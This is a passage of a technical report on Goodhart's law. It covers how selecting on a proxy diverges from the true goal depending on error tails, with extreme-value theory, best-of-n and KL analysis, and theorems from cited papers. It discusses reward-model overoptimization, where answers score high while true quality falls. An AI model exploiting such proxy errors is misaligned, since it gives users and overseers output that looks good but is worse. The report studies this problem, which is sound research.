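# How a proxy and the true goal diverge under strong optimization: tail models and evidence

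## A proxy, a goal and the error between them

People and machines often cannot measure the *goal* they are pursuing, so they rank their options by a *proxy*, something they can measure. Goodhart's law is the observation that the harder they select on the proxy, the worse a guide to the goal it tends to become. Under strong selection, the value of the goal may rise without limit, level off, fall back to what a random choice would give, or fall below that. A literal reading of the law, that strong selection always ruins the goal, is therefore wrong. The outcome depends mostly on how often the proxy's errors are very large, and on whether they are larger for bad options than for good ones.

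Academic committees face this problem when they rank papers by citations because they have no time to read them all. The United Kingdom's 2021 research assessment, in which more than a thousand experts scored articles for originality, significance and rigour, allows a test of how well citations track quality. In *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) compared those scores with citation counts, adjusted for field and year, for 87,739 articles. The two correlated positively in every field, from a very weak 0.1 to a strong 0.5, but no field had a citation level above which every article was excellent. Selecting the most cited papers is therefore better than selecting at random, but it does not reliably select the best ones.

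The standard example in artificial intelligence is choosing among a language model's answers. The model can write many answers to one question, but people need time and care to judge which is most helpful or accurate. Engineers usually get around this, as OpenAI describes, by training a second model, a *reward model*, to predict human preferences and using its scores as the proxy. The system can then write sixty-four answers and return the one with the highest score. Some answers score well because they are good, and others because the reward model scores them too high. Experimenters have seen true quality fall while the score kept rising, which they call overoptimization.

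In a discussion of monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone seeking control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its popular wording in 1997, in *‘Improving ratings’*, an article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

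### Four mechanisms and one model

That sentence covers several different things that can go wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separated four:

- *Regressional*: a high proxy score is partly luck, so whoever selects high scores also selects the luck.
- *Extremal*: very high scores occur under conditions unlike those in which anyone checked the proxy. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for.
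- *Causal*: someone intervenes on the proxy, or on something tied to it, in a way that breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who alters the grades has raised the grades and taught nobody anything.
- *Adversarial*: other people respond to the proxy for ends of their own. The stock example, probably legend, is the colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed cobras.

Most of the mathematics starts from a much smaller model. Write U for an option's proxy score, V for its value on the goal, and X for the error, so that

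U = V + X.

In the basic version, X is independent of V, so an option's error has the same distribution whether the option is good or bad. This version captures only the regressional mechanism. Under the extremal mechanism, the error behaves differently in different regions, so it is no longer independent. The model also leaves out causal and adversarial effects, which change the options themselves once someone starts to optimize, because it holds the population of options fixed and only selects from it. Independence is an optimistic assumption even for selection alone, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), who use this notation in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, concede that real reward models seem to violate it.

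This report starts with the regressional mechanism partly because it is unavoidable. Any inexact measure has some error, and selection favours options whose error happens to be positive. If the goal value V and the error X are both normal with mean zero and equal spread, an option that scores 4 has an expected goal value of 2 and an expected error of 2. Manheim and Garrabrant assumed normal noise of this kind, under which selecting for a higher score still raises the expected goal value, but by less than the score rises. Their category leaves open whether selection still helps when the noise has another shape, and we can use the additive model to find out.

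The usual summary of a proxy's quality is its correlation with the goal, the covariance of U and V divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when there is no linear relation. With independent error, X contributes nothing to the covariance, which is simply the variance of V, while the variance of U is the variance of V plus that of X. Let the *noise ratio* ε be the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. Then, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, put it,

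correlation of U and V = 1/√(1 + ε²).

Equal spreads, ε = 1, give a correlation of 0.71. Run backwards, the formula turns the citation figures into noise ratios: about 1.7 in the fields with a correlation of 0.5, and about 10 in those with 0.1. (This takes some rescaling, since citations and expert scores come in different units. One can always stretch the proxy so that the leftover error is uncorrelated with the goal. No stretching will make it independent.)

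A correlation is computed over all the options, but strong selection keeps only the few with the highest proxy scores. Two proxies with the same noise ratio, and so the same correlation with the goal, can therefore differ completely in how well their top scorers do on the goal, depending on the tail of the error distribution.

### Light and heavy tails

The tail of X is the probability that X exceeds t, written P(X > t), for large t. A *light* tail falls at least as fast as some exponential. A *heavy* tail falls more slowly than every exponential, which means that e^(st) P(X > t) goes to infinity as t grows, for every s > 0.

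The normal distribution is light-tailed, with a tail that shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2) when the standard deviation is 1. The exponential distribution, with tail e^(−t), is on the border between light and heavy and counts as light. A lognormal variable, one whose logarithm is normal, is heavy-tailed even though its mean, variance and all higher moments are finite. *Power laws*, for which P(X > t) is proportional to t^(−a), have even heavier tails. The exponent a is the *tail index*, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. The Pareto distribution follows a power law exactly above its minimum. Student's t distribution follows one approximately in both tails, with a equal to its degrees of freedom.

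A power law with tail index a has a finite mean only if a > 1 and a finite variance only if a > 2, so the correlation formula requires a > 2. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the exponent of the density instead of the tail, which is larger by one, so their condition that it exceed 3 is the same requirement.

The differences between tail models are easier to see from one calculation than from the formulas. We take the level that an error exceeds once in a thousand draws, double it, and calculate how often an error exceeds the doubled level.

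| Error distribution | Tail | Chance of exceeding twice the 1-in-1,000 level | Limit law for the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | light | 3 in 10 billion | Gumbel |
| Exponential | light (borderline) | 1 in 1 million | Gumbel |
| Lognormal (log has standard deviation 1) | heavy | 1 in 13,000 | Gumbel |
| Pareto, a = 3 | heavy, power law | 1 in 8,000 | Fréchet |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | heavy, power law | 1 in 7,800 | Fréchet |

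A normal error almost never reaches the doubled level. If the error instead follows a power law with index 3, reaching the doubled level is only eight times rarer than reaching the original one, and doubling the level again makes it another eight times rarer.

Theorems about heavy tails often require a slightly stronger property. A distribution is *subexponential* if, for two independent draws X₁ and X₂, the ratio of P(X₁ + X₂ > t) to P(X₁ > t) tends to 2 as t grows. The chance that at least one of two draws exceeds a high level t is almost exactly twice the chance that one given draw does, so a ratio of 2 means that a very large sum almost always comes from one enormous draw and one ordinary one. For exponential draws with mean 1, the ratio is 1 + t, which grows without bound because the two draws can share a large total in any proportion. The lognormal, Pareto and Student-t distributions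 are all subexponential, as are the other heavy-tailed distributions in common use. (Some statisticians use the same word for tails at least as light as an exponential, which is nearly the opposite.) The property matters for Goodhart's law because a proxy score is a sum, V + X, and anyone who selects a very high score has to ask which term made it high.

Strictly speaking, a reward model's scores can't be heavy-tailed, because its inputs are texts of limited length, so there are finitely many of them and the scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues therefore call an error effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

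### The largest of many draws

Searching through n options gives the error n chances to be large, so the largest error tends to grow with n. As a rule of thumb, the typical maximum of n independent draws is the level that about one draw in n exceeds (Pruszczyk and Schehr, 2026, *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics*). That level is 1 − 1/n for uniform draws between 0 and 1, ln n for exponential draws, roughly σ√(2 ln n) for normal draws with standard deviation σ, and about n/π for Cauchy draws (Student's t with one degree of freedom).

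With a thousand draws the typical maximum is thus about 6.9 for the exponential, 3.1 for the standard normal and 318 for the Cauchy. With a million it is 13.8, 4.8 and 318,000. (The square-root formula would give 3.7 and 5.3 for the normal. Pruszczyk and Schehr warn that its corrections are unusually large, which is worth remembering whenever an asymptotic result meets a realistic n.)

Subtract a suitable centre from the maximum, divide by a suitable scale, and its distribution settles down as n grows. For independent draws there are only three forms it can settle into:

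- The *Gumbel* law, with cumulative distribution exp(−e^(−y)), applies when the draws have no upper limit and a tail that falls faster than every power law.
- The *Fréchet* law, exp(−y^(−a)) for positive y, applies to power-law tails with index a. The typical maximum grows like n^(1/a), and it fluctuates by amounts as large as itself.
- The *Weibull* law, exp(−|y|^k) for negative y, applies when the draws have a finite upper limit and their density near it behaves like a power of the distance to it. The number k, which is positive, depends on that power.

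A goal scored on a fixed scale belongs to the Weibull case. Its score cannot exceed the top of the scale, however long the search, while an error with no such limit can keep growing. The Gumbel class includes both the normal distribution, which is light-tailed, and the lognormal, which is heavy-tailed, so finding that a reward model's maxima fit a Gumbel law would not show whether its errors are heavy-tailed.

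### Three ways to optimize

"Optimizing the proxy" can mean several procedures, and theorists have settled on three that they can analyse.

One way to optimize for U is to rank all options by it and keep only the best-scoring fraction q, the *selected fraction*. A smaller q means stronger optimization. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this method, and Kwa and colleagues do the equivalent when they condition on U exceeding a threshold. They suggest this conditioning could model an agent that takes any option it finds good enough.

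*Best-of-n* sampling draws n options and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For a language model, the draws come from the *base policy*, the model before any optimization for the proxy. If r is an option's rank by proxy score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, then r is uniform under the base policy and the winner's rank has density n·r^(n−1). *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this density is concentrated very close to 1. With n = 64, nearly half of all winners come from above the 99th percentile, a region that hardly affects an average measure of the reward model's accuracy.

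*Maximizing the proxy minus a penalty.* Training can change the model itself so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. Left unchecked it may drift far from the base policy, into outputs on which nobody has tested the reward model, so engineers usually subtract a charge for distance:

expected U − β × (divergence from the base policy).

A small β is a light charge and permits strong optimization.

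The divergence in that formula is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also serves as a common scale for all three procedures. If Q is the base policy and P the optimized one, it is the sum over all outputs y of P(y) × ln(P(y)/Q(y)), measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as P puts weight on outputs that are rare under Q. Keeping the top fraction q makes each surviving option 1/q times as likely as before, so the divergence is −ln q, or 4.6 nats for the top 1%.

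The value for best-of-n takes one more step. The ratio of the winner's density to the uniform one is n·r^(n−1), so the divergence is the winner's average of ln n + (n − 1) ln r. The average of ln r for the winner is −1/n, which leaves

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Keeping only the top 1/n would give ln n, which is nearly a full nat more at the two larger values. Best-of-n gives less because its winner sometimes falls below the top 1/n. The logarithm also limits how far best-of-n can go in practice. OpenAI's researchers have reached 10 nats with reinforcement learning, but best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per question to do the same.

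Researchers long quoted this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even if best-of-n returns the better output every time, its divergence from the base policy is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives more than 3 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing with n. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, lists the same bound beside others for related divergences. The error is small when repeats among the n samples are unlikely. If no output has probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. Paragraph-length answers usually repeat rarely enough for the error to be small, but yes-or-no answers do not.

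The penalized problem also has an exact solution, which Beirami and colleagues give as P(y) proportional to Q(y) × e^(U(y)/β). This reweights each output's probability under the base policy Q by an exponential of its score U(y). With β = 1, if one answer scores two points higher than another, the reweighting multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e², about 7.4. The reweighting is well defined only if the average of e^(U/β) under the base policy is finite. By the definition of a heavy tail, that average is infinite at every β for a heavy-tailed proxy, so no optimal policy of this form exists.

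However, two methods can produce different results at the same KL divergence. OpenAI reports that best-of-n achieves more than reinforcement learning when divergence is limited to a small number of nats, so a curve of goal against divergence for one method does not apply to the other.

### Does correlation survive, and does the goal keep rising?

Suppose someone optimizes a proxy harder and harder and wants to know whether Goodhart's law has struck. Two checks suggest themselves. One is the *tail correlation*, the correlation of U and V among the selected options only. The other is the average of V among those options. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, used both to define four outcomes in the limit of extreme selection:

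| Outcome | Tail correlation | Expected goal among the selected |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays positive | rises to its maximum |
| Benign | falls to zero | rises to its maximum |
| Weak | no condition | stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | no condition | falls to its minimum |

"Maximum" and "minimum" mean the ends of the goal's range, which may be infinite. A correlation can be positive at every threshold and still approach zero, which satisfies the formal conditions for both "no Goodhart" and "benign". The two cases are distinct only if "stays positive" means staying above some fixed positive number.

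People easily confuse the two checks, which can give opposite impressions. Take V and X normal and independent with ε = 1, and measure V in standard deviations from its mean. Over all options, the correlation is 0.71 and the average goal is 0. Among the top 1% by proxy, the correlation is 0.30 and the average goal is 1.9. Among the top 0.01%, they are 0.22 and 2.8. The correlation falls because the selected options all have nearly the same proxy score, so the remaining differences among them are mostly differences in error. The average goal still rises without limit as selection gets stronger, so someone who watched only the correlation would stop early and miss further gains.

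The literature's use of "weak" and "strong" can cause the same confusion. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier defined the terms by the tail correlation alone, with "weak" meaning near zero and "strong" meaning negative. The normal example is weak by that definition but benign by Majka and El-Mhamdi's later one. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's case of a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a power-law error, the tail correlation turns negative, which they call strong. But the average goal rises and then falls back towards its starting level, which Majka and El-Mhamdi's table classes as weak. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) still ties "weak" to a vanishing correlation and "strong" to a negative one, though it adds a falling goal to the latter.

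Kwa and colleagues also use the term *catastrophic Goodhart* for extreme optimization that leaves the expected goal no higher than it would be without optimization. If selection ends up raising only the error, so that the expected goal returns exactly to its starting average, the outcome is catastrophic in their sense but only weak in Majka and El-Mhamdi's, because that average is above the goal's minimum.

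## How the tail of the error decides where the goal ends up

In the basic model, the error X is independent of the goal V, and selection keeps only the options whose proxy score V + X is at least t. An option with goal value v passes if X ≥ t − v. The distribution of V among the options that pass is therefore the original distribution with each value v reweighted in proportion to P(X ≥ t − v). Better options can pass with a smaller error, so they gain weight relative to worse ones. When t is large, the expected goal among the options that pass depends on the size of this advantage.

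Suppose one option is worth 1, another is worth 0, and an option passes if its value plus an error is at least 20. The better option then needs an error of at least 19, and the other needs one of at least 20. With standard normal errors, the better option is about 310 million times as likely to pass. With errors from a Laplace distribution of scale 1, which has an exponential tail on each side, it is 2.7 times as likely. With Student-t errors with 3 degrees of freedom, which have a power-law tail, it is 1.17 times as likely. At a threshold of 200, the ratio exceeds 10^86 for normal errors, stays at 2.7 for Laplace errors and falls to 1.015 for Student-t errors. Depending on the error's tail, very strong selection can therefore separate good options from bad ones almost perfectly, by a fixed factor, or hardly at all.

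### A goal with a maximum

Gui and colleagues turned this comparison into a theorem for goals with a limited range. Let f be the density of the error, and call the slope of −ln f(x) its *decay rate* at x. A decay rate of 0.1 means that the density falls by about 10% when the error grows by one unit. Suppose the decay rate approaches a limit c as x grows, where c may be zero or infinite. Suppose also that f is positive everywhere and that the goal has some chance of coming arbitrarily close to its maximum. Then, as the proxy score rises, the expected goal tends to

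E[V·e^(cV)] / E[e^(cV)].

This is the mean of the original distribution after *tilting*, which multiplies the weight of each value v by e^(cv) and rescales the total to 1. An option with one more unit of goal needs one less unit of error to reach the same score, and at extreme scores an error one unit smaller is e^c times as likely. The tilt changes nothing when c = 0 and moves all the weight to the maximum as c goes to infinity.

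| Error | Decay rate at large x | Limit c | Expected goal at extreme scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation σ | x/σ² | infinite | its maximum |
| Laplace or logistic, scale b | 1/b | 1/b | a plateau between its original mean and its maximum |
| Student-t, a degrees of freedom | about (a + 1)/x | 0 | its original mean |
| Lognormal tail (log has standard deviation 1) | about (ln x)/x | 0 | its original mean |
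| Tail like e^(−√x) | about 1/(2√x) | 0 | its original mean |

The theorem concerns options with one exact score, but if the expected goal approaches a limit as the score rises, its average over all options above a threshold approaches the same limit as the threshold rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi's term "weak Goodhart" covers both the plateau and the return to the mean, although extreme selection keeps part of its gain at a plateau and loses all of it in a return to the mean.

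In the simplest case, half the options are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0). The odds that an option with score u is good are then f(u − 1)/f(u), where f is the density of the error. For Laplace errors of scale 1, this ratio is exactly e at any score of at least 1, so the chance that the option is good is e/(1 + e), or about 0.73, whether the score is 1 or 100.

The next table compares this proxy with two others whose errors have the same standard deviation, √2. All three proxies have a noise ratio of about 2.8 and a correlation of exactly 1/3 with the goal.

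| Proxy score | Good options, normal error | Good options, Laplace error | Good options, Student-t error (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 73% | 69% |
| 2 | 68% | 73% | 80% |
| 5 | 90% | 73% | 69% |
| 10 | 99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

At a score of 2, the heavy-tailed proxy is the most reliable of the three. For a given standard deviation, a heavy-tailed error has to be small most of the time to make up for the rare occasions when it is huge. At a score of 10 the same proxy is the least reliable. (Such scores are not equally common. About one option in 1,400 scores above 10 with the Student-t error, one in 24,000 with the Laplace error and one in 20 billion with the normal error.)

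The height of the plateau depends on the scale of the error and on how common good options were before selection. Halving the Laplace scale to 0.5 raises the plateau from 73% to 88%, and a scale of 0.25 raises it to 98%. If only one option in a hundred is good and the scale is 1, the plateau is 2.7%. Selection has then nearly tripled the share of good options, but a higher threshold won't raise it further, so when good options are rare, a plateau can be almost as disappointing as a return to the mean.

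Gui and colleagues proved that if some fixed share of the errors, however small, comes from a power law and the rest are normal or exponential, the expected goal still returns to its original mean in the limit. If one in a thousand of the normal errors from the table is replaced, at random, with a draw from the Student-t, the chance that an option is good still climbs to 95% at a score of 7, but it then falls to 82% at 8, 63% at 9 and 60% at 10. Normal errors of that size are so rare that nearly every option scoring 9 or more got its score through a Student-t draw. Testing the proxy on ordinary options would reveal almost nothing about this effect.

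### When a higher score is worse news

As the score increased, the expected goal rose and then fell with Student-t errors, but never fell with normal or Laplace errors. This difference depends on the whole shape of the error's density as well as its tail. A density is *log-concave* if its logarithm is concave, which means its decay rate never decreases as x increases. The normal, Laplace and logistic densities are all log-concave.

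Gui and colleagues proved that if the error is log-concave, the expected goal never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of a bounded goal. When the score rises by one unit, an option with any given goal value needs one more unit of error to reach it. Options at every goal value therefore become rarer, by a proportion that depends on the decay rate at the error they need. Better options need smaller errors, and the decay rate of a log-concave error never decreases as the error grows. Better options therefore become rarer by no greater a proportion than worse ones, so the expected goal cannot fall. For normal errors, the expected goal rises per unit of score by the variance of the goal among options with that score, divided by the variance of the error.

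The converse also holds. If an error is not log-concave, there is some two-valued goal for which a higher score sometimes means that an option is less likely to be good. The decay rate of the Student-t error in the table increases up to x = √2 and decreases afterwards. An option with score u has an error of u if it is bad and u − 1 if it is good, so the chance that it is good must peak at a score between √2 and 1 + √2, and the exact value is 2.

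An error can have a light tail without being log-concave, and then the expected goal may fall a long way before it recovers. Suppose errors are standard normal, except that 1 time in 100 a glitch adds 10 points. Again let half the options be good. An option that scores 4 has a 97% chance of being good, but one that scores 7 has only a 3% chance. Nearly every option that scores 7 has had the glitch. A good option needs an error of 6 to get that score and a bad one needs an error of 7, which is more common because it is closer to the glitch's typical 10. At a score of 14, the chance is back to 97%. Both components of the error have normal tails, so the expected goal approaches its maximum as the score keeps rising. Someone who had tested scores only up to 7 would have predicted that the goal would stay low.

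Here, options with a score of exactly 7 are much worse than average, but options with a score of 7 *or more* are not, since just over 50% of them are good. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical blog post from May 2023, contains a short proof that with independent error, selecting everything above a threshold is never worse on average than choosing at random. If the error is fixed at x, an option passes the threshold t when its goal value is at least t − x, and dropping the options below some level cannot lower the average of those that remain. This is true for every x, so it is true on average over all of them. The strong form of Goodhart's law, in which the goal falls to its minimum, is therefore impossible with independent error.

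### A goal without a maximum

If the goal has no upper limit, a very high score could come from a huge error, a huge goal value or some of each. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the companion post to that proof, plots each option with its error on the horizontal axis and its goal value on the vertical one. Options with the same score lie on a line that slopes down at 45 degrees, and selecting harder moves the line outward. The outcome depends on where along the line the options are most concentrated.

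Suppose the densities of the goal and the error are both proportional to e^(−|x|^m). The pairs of goal and error that add up to a given high score form a diagonal line. When m is greater than 1, the contours of equal probability bulge outward, so the most likely point on the line is its middle, and a high score tends to come from both goal and error. With standard normal densities and a score of 4, an even split is 55 times as likely as a score made of error alone. When m is less than 1, the contours curve inward between the axes, so the most likely points are where the score is all goal or all error. With densities proportional to e^(−√|x|) and a score of 100, either of these is about 63 times as likely as an even split. When m is exactly 1, the contours are diamonds, and every split from all goal to all error is equally likely.

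The behaviour for m below 1 illustrates the *principle of the single large jump* noted earlier, that when a sum of subexponential draws is very large, one draw accounts for nearly all of it. If the goal and the error have the same heavy tail, each produces about half of the extreme scores, so the average goal among the selected options keeps rising, at about half the rate of the score.

If one tail is heavier, an extreme score almost always comes from that component. In the post's main example, the error has density proportional to e^(−2√|x|) and the goal has a tail that falls like e^(−v^0.8). Both are heavy-tailed, but the error is much more so. At a level of 100, the exponent is −20 for the error and about −40 for the goal, so a score of 100 is hundreds of millions of times as likely to be all error as all goal. As the threshold rises, the expected goal first rises, then falls back to its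 original mean.

Kwa and colleagues later published the general result as their Theorem 5. It has three conditions besides independence:

- The goal V has a finite mean.
- The error X is subexponential.
- The goal's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t. Precisely, t^p × P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to 0 for some p greater than 1.

Under these conditions, the expected value of the goal among options scoring at least t approaches its original mean as t goes to infinity. A bounded goal always satisfies the third condition, so the theorem also covers the return to the mean in the bounded case.

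The proof splits the possible values of V into four regions and shows that none of them can change the average. It uses a cut-off h that grows slowly with t. In the proof's illustration, t is 25 and h is 4, so the boundaries are −4, 4 and 21.

1. *V below −h.* Such values were already rare, and selection makes them rarer, since they need an error even larger than t.
2. *V between −h and h.* As h grows, this region comes to hold almost all of the original distribution. An option here needs an error somewhere between t − h and t + h, and a subexponential tail is so flat over that stretch that every option in the region has nearly the same chance of passing. The distribution of V therefore keeps its shape.
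3. *V between h and t − h.* Here both the goal and the error have to be moderately large. By the single-large-jump principle, that combination is much rarer than one enormous error.
4. *V above t − h.* Here the goal alone nearly reaches the threshold. Its tail is so much lighter than the error's that these options are too few to affect the average, even though each of them counts for about t or more.

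The fourth region shows why the theorem needs a factor of t, since a goal tail that is merely lighter than the error's isn't enough. Suppose the error follows a power law with index 2.5 and the goal one with index 3. The share of top scorers that score high because of the goal then shrinks like 1/√t. But each of those options has a goal value of about t or more, so together they raise the average by roughly √t, which grows without limit. Almost all the selected options are ordinary, and the average is high because of a few with very large goal values. Whether that counts as success depends on how many options the selector uses. A fund that backs hundreds of projects can rely on those few, while someone who picks a single option will almost certainly get an ordinary one. For power laws, the average goal value returns to its original mean only if the goal's index exceeds the error's by more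 than 1.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that the theorem also applies with the goal and the error swapped. If the error's tail is lighter than the goal's by more than a factor of t, the expected error returns to its original mean, and the goal accounts for the rest of the score. In this model, a proxy with heavy-tailed errors is therefore safe to optimize if the goal's tail is heavier by that margin.

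Theorem 6 of Kwa and colleagues shows that the expected goal rises without limit if the error's tail falls so fast that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to 0. The goal must have a finite mean and no upper limit, but its tail can otherwise have any shape. The proof compares options with V below some level, say 50, to those with V above 51. Options in the lower group need an error greater than t − 50 to be selected, while an error greater than t − 51 is enough for those in the upper group. As t grows, the larger error becomes vanishingly unlikely relative to the smaller one, so the lower group's share of the selected options tends to 0. The same argument works for any level, so the expected goal eventually passes every level.

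Normal errors meet this condition. Exponential and Laplace errors do not, although they are light-tailed, because their ratio settles at a positive constant. With such errors, the expected goal can level off even when the goal has no maximum. If the goal is standard normal and the error is Laplace with scale 1, selection in the limit multiplies the weight on each goal value v by e^v, which turns a normal distribution centred on 0 into one centred on 1. No amount of selection raises the expected goal above 1. A normal error with the same standard deviation would give an expected goal of one third of the score, however high the score. Light-tailed error is therefore safe only if its tail falls faster than every exponential or the goal's own tail is heavy enough for the expected goal to keep rising.

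The main example in the two posts is an AI system that writes proposals for AI safety research. People rate the proposals, and only the highest-rated ones are kept. The true quality of a proposal is V, and the raters' error is X. Nobody knows how heavy the tail of V is, so *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* recommends making the raters' errors light-tailed, to be safe. The post also acknowledges that training a model on ratings differs from filtering its outputs by them, and that more ambitious plans probably vary more in quality and are harder to judge, so X would depend on V.

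### An older result about outliers

Statisticians had studied the same mathematics decades earlier in Bayesian inference, which combines a prior distribution for an unknown quantity with an imperfect measurement to work out what to believe about that quantity. Here, the goal corresponds to the unknown quantity and the proxy score to the measurement. An extremely high score is then an outlier, meaning a measurement far from what the prior would lead one to expect.

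*Bayesian surprise* (2017), a short post on a statistics blog, compares two cases. In the first, the prior is standard normal and the measurement error is Cauchy, a power law with index 1. As the measurement grows, the most probable value of the unknown quantity falls back toward 0, and for a measurement of 10 it is about 0.2. In the second, the prior is Cauchy and the error is normal. The most probable value then follows the measurement, and for a measurement of 10 it is about 9.8. If both distributions are normal with equal spread, the most probable value is half the measurement, or 5 in this example. If both are Cauchy, the posterior has two peaks, one near 0 and one near the measurement, which is another instance of the single-large-jump principle.

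When two sources of information disagree badly, heavy-tailed modelling favours the one with the lighter tail. *Robustness to outliers in location–scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015) credits Bruno de Finetti with first describing this approach. In *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, Andrade and O'Hagan (2006) credit Philip Dawid's 1973 work and a series of papers by O'Hagan from 1979 onwards with giving conditions under which the conflicting data, or the prior, have no effect on the conclusion.

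These statisticians saw the return to the prior as an advantage, because a sensible estimate should ignore an extreme measurement, and a model with normal errors can't. But selecting on a proxy means looking for extreme measurements. By the same calculation, the options selected this way are expected to be no better on the true goal than options picked at random.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* mentions that its results had not turned up elsewhere in the literature, though statisticians had by then known the underlying phenomenon for at least fifty years. The condition about a factor of t matters because a distribution can return to its original shape while its mean does not return to its original value. With the power laws of index 3 and 2.5, almost all of the probability returns to the prior, but the mean goes to infinity.

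### Is a return to the average catastrophic?

One reader of the two blog posts objected to calling a return to the starting average "catastrophic", since that is where everyone started. The reader wrote that an AI company might take the theorem as reassurance that optimizing a bad proxy does no harm even in the worst case, so there is no reason to slow down.

The reply was that the posts had borrowed the word from "catastrophic forgetting", the standard machine learning term for a model losing one skill entirely while it learns another. Such a model does no better or worse than chance at the old skill. The posts had not looked for outcomes below the starting average because independence rules them out. According to the same reply, errors that depend on the goal are probably the more important problem overall, and the starting point may itself be bad. If training that is supposed to make a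 model safe leaves it no safer than before, nobody should release it. For a system powerful enough to change the world in arbitrary ways, a typical action from its starting distribution could be a disaster.

The objection is right that most readers will take the word to mean a loss. But the theorem does not provide the reassurance that the reader feared. The expected goal has a floor only because the theorem assumes that the error is independent of the goal, and the floor fails when errors tend to be larger for bad options. Even with independence, the floor is only as good as the average option. Ending up with an average answer just wastes some computing time if all sixty-four candidates are competent, but it leaves no protection for someone who needed the selection to weed out dangerous options.

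## How fast correlation decays among the top scorers

With normal goals and errors, the tail correlation falls towards zero as selection gets stronger, although the average goal keeps rising. The sign of the tail correlation is therefore a better guide than its size to whether further selection will help. With independent errors, the sign depends mostly on the error's tail.

### Normal goals and normal errors

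Measure the goal V and the proxy U in standard deviations from their means, and let ρ be their overall correlation. If both are normal, V equals ρU plus a remainder that is independent of U and has variance 1 − ρ². Selecting by score changes the distribution of U but leaves the remainder alone. Let k be the variance of U among the selected options, which was 1 before selection. Among those options, the covariance of V and U is ρk and the variance of V is ρ²k + 1 − ρ², so

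tail correlation = ρ√k / √(ρ²k + 1 − ρ²).

In *Investigating Extreme Dependences*, Malevergne and Sornette (2002) credit this formula to a 1997 paper by Boyer and colleagues. Their own interest is finance, where analysts want to know whether share prices move together more closely during a crash.

The correlation falls because k, the variance of the selected options' proxy scores as a fraction of the variance across all options, shrinks as the threshold rises. Normal tails drop so steeply that nearly all the selected options score just above the threshold. Malevergne and Sornette compare this to a particle that a spring pulls towards zero but a wall at the threshold holds back. The further out the wall, the harder the spring presses the particle against it. For the top 1%, k is 0.097, and for a distant threshold z it is roughly 1/z².

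For ρ = 0.9, which is a noise ratio of 0.48, the formula gives these values:

| Options kept | Tail correlation | Limiting formula | Average goal (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | – | 0 |
| Top 10% | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.6 |
| Top 1% | 0.54 | 0.68 | 2.4 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.43 | 0.48 | 3.6 |
| Top millionth | 0.36 | 0.39 | 4.5 |
| Top billionth | 0.30 | 0.32 | 5.5 |

The limiting formula comes from letting the selected fraction q go to zero. The threshold z then grows like √(2 ln(1/q)), ρ²k becomes negligible beside 1 − ρ², and ρ/√(1 − ρ²) is the same thing as 1/ε, so

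tail correlation ≈ 1/(ε√(2 ln(1/q))).

The correlation decays extremely slowly. Halving it requires raising q to about the fourth power, for example from one option in a million to one in 10²⁴. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a version that subtracts two smaller terms, ln ln(1/q²) and ln 2π, under the square root. It locates the threshold more exactly, but for the top 1% it gives a correlation of 0.91, further from the true 0.54 than the simple formula's 0.68. Neither approximation is much use for ordinary amounts of selection, and the exact formula is easy enough to compute.

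El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selection with normal errors is essentially safe as long as the fraction selected, q, stays above roughly e^(−1/(2ε²)). This threshold is 12% for ρ = 0.9 and one in 50 billion for ρ = 0.99. The tail correlation at these thresholds is 0.66 and 0.71, so they are in effect suggesting that selection stop when the tail correlation drops to about 0.7.

When errors are normal, optimization remains useful even as the tail correlation approaches zero from above, contrary to the description in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. The average goal value among the top fraction q is exactly ρ times what a perfect measure would achieve with the same q. With ρ = 0.9, selecting by the proxy captures 90% of the possible gain at both the top 10% and the top billionth.

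A low correlation among the top scorers is also not evidence that the proxy has changed, because the correlation depends on which options are sampled. If an evaluator tests the proxy with ρ = 0.9 on only the top 1% and bottom 1% together, the same formula gives a correlation of 0.98. Including both extremes raises the variance of the scores to 7.2, whereas keeping only the top 1% cuts it to 0.097. An evaluator who wants to know how the proxy ranks the best candidates should leave the bad ones out of the test.

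### Which variable the noise is independent of

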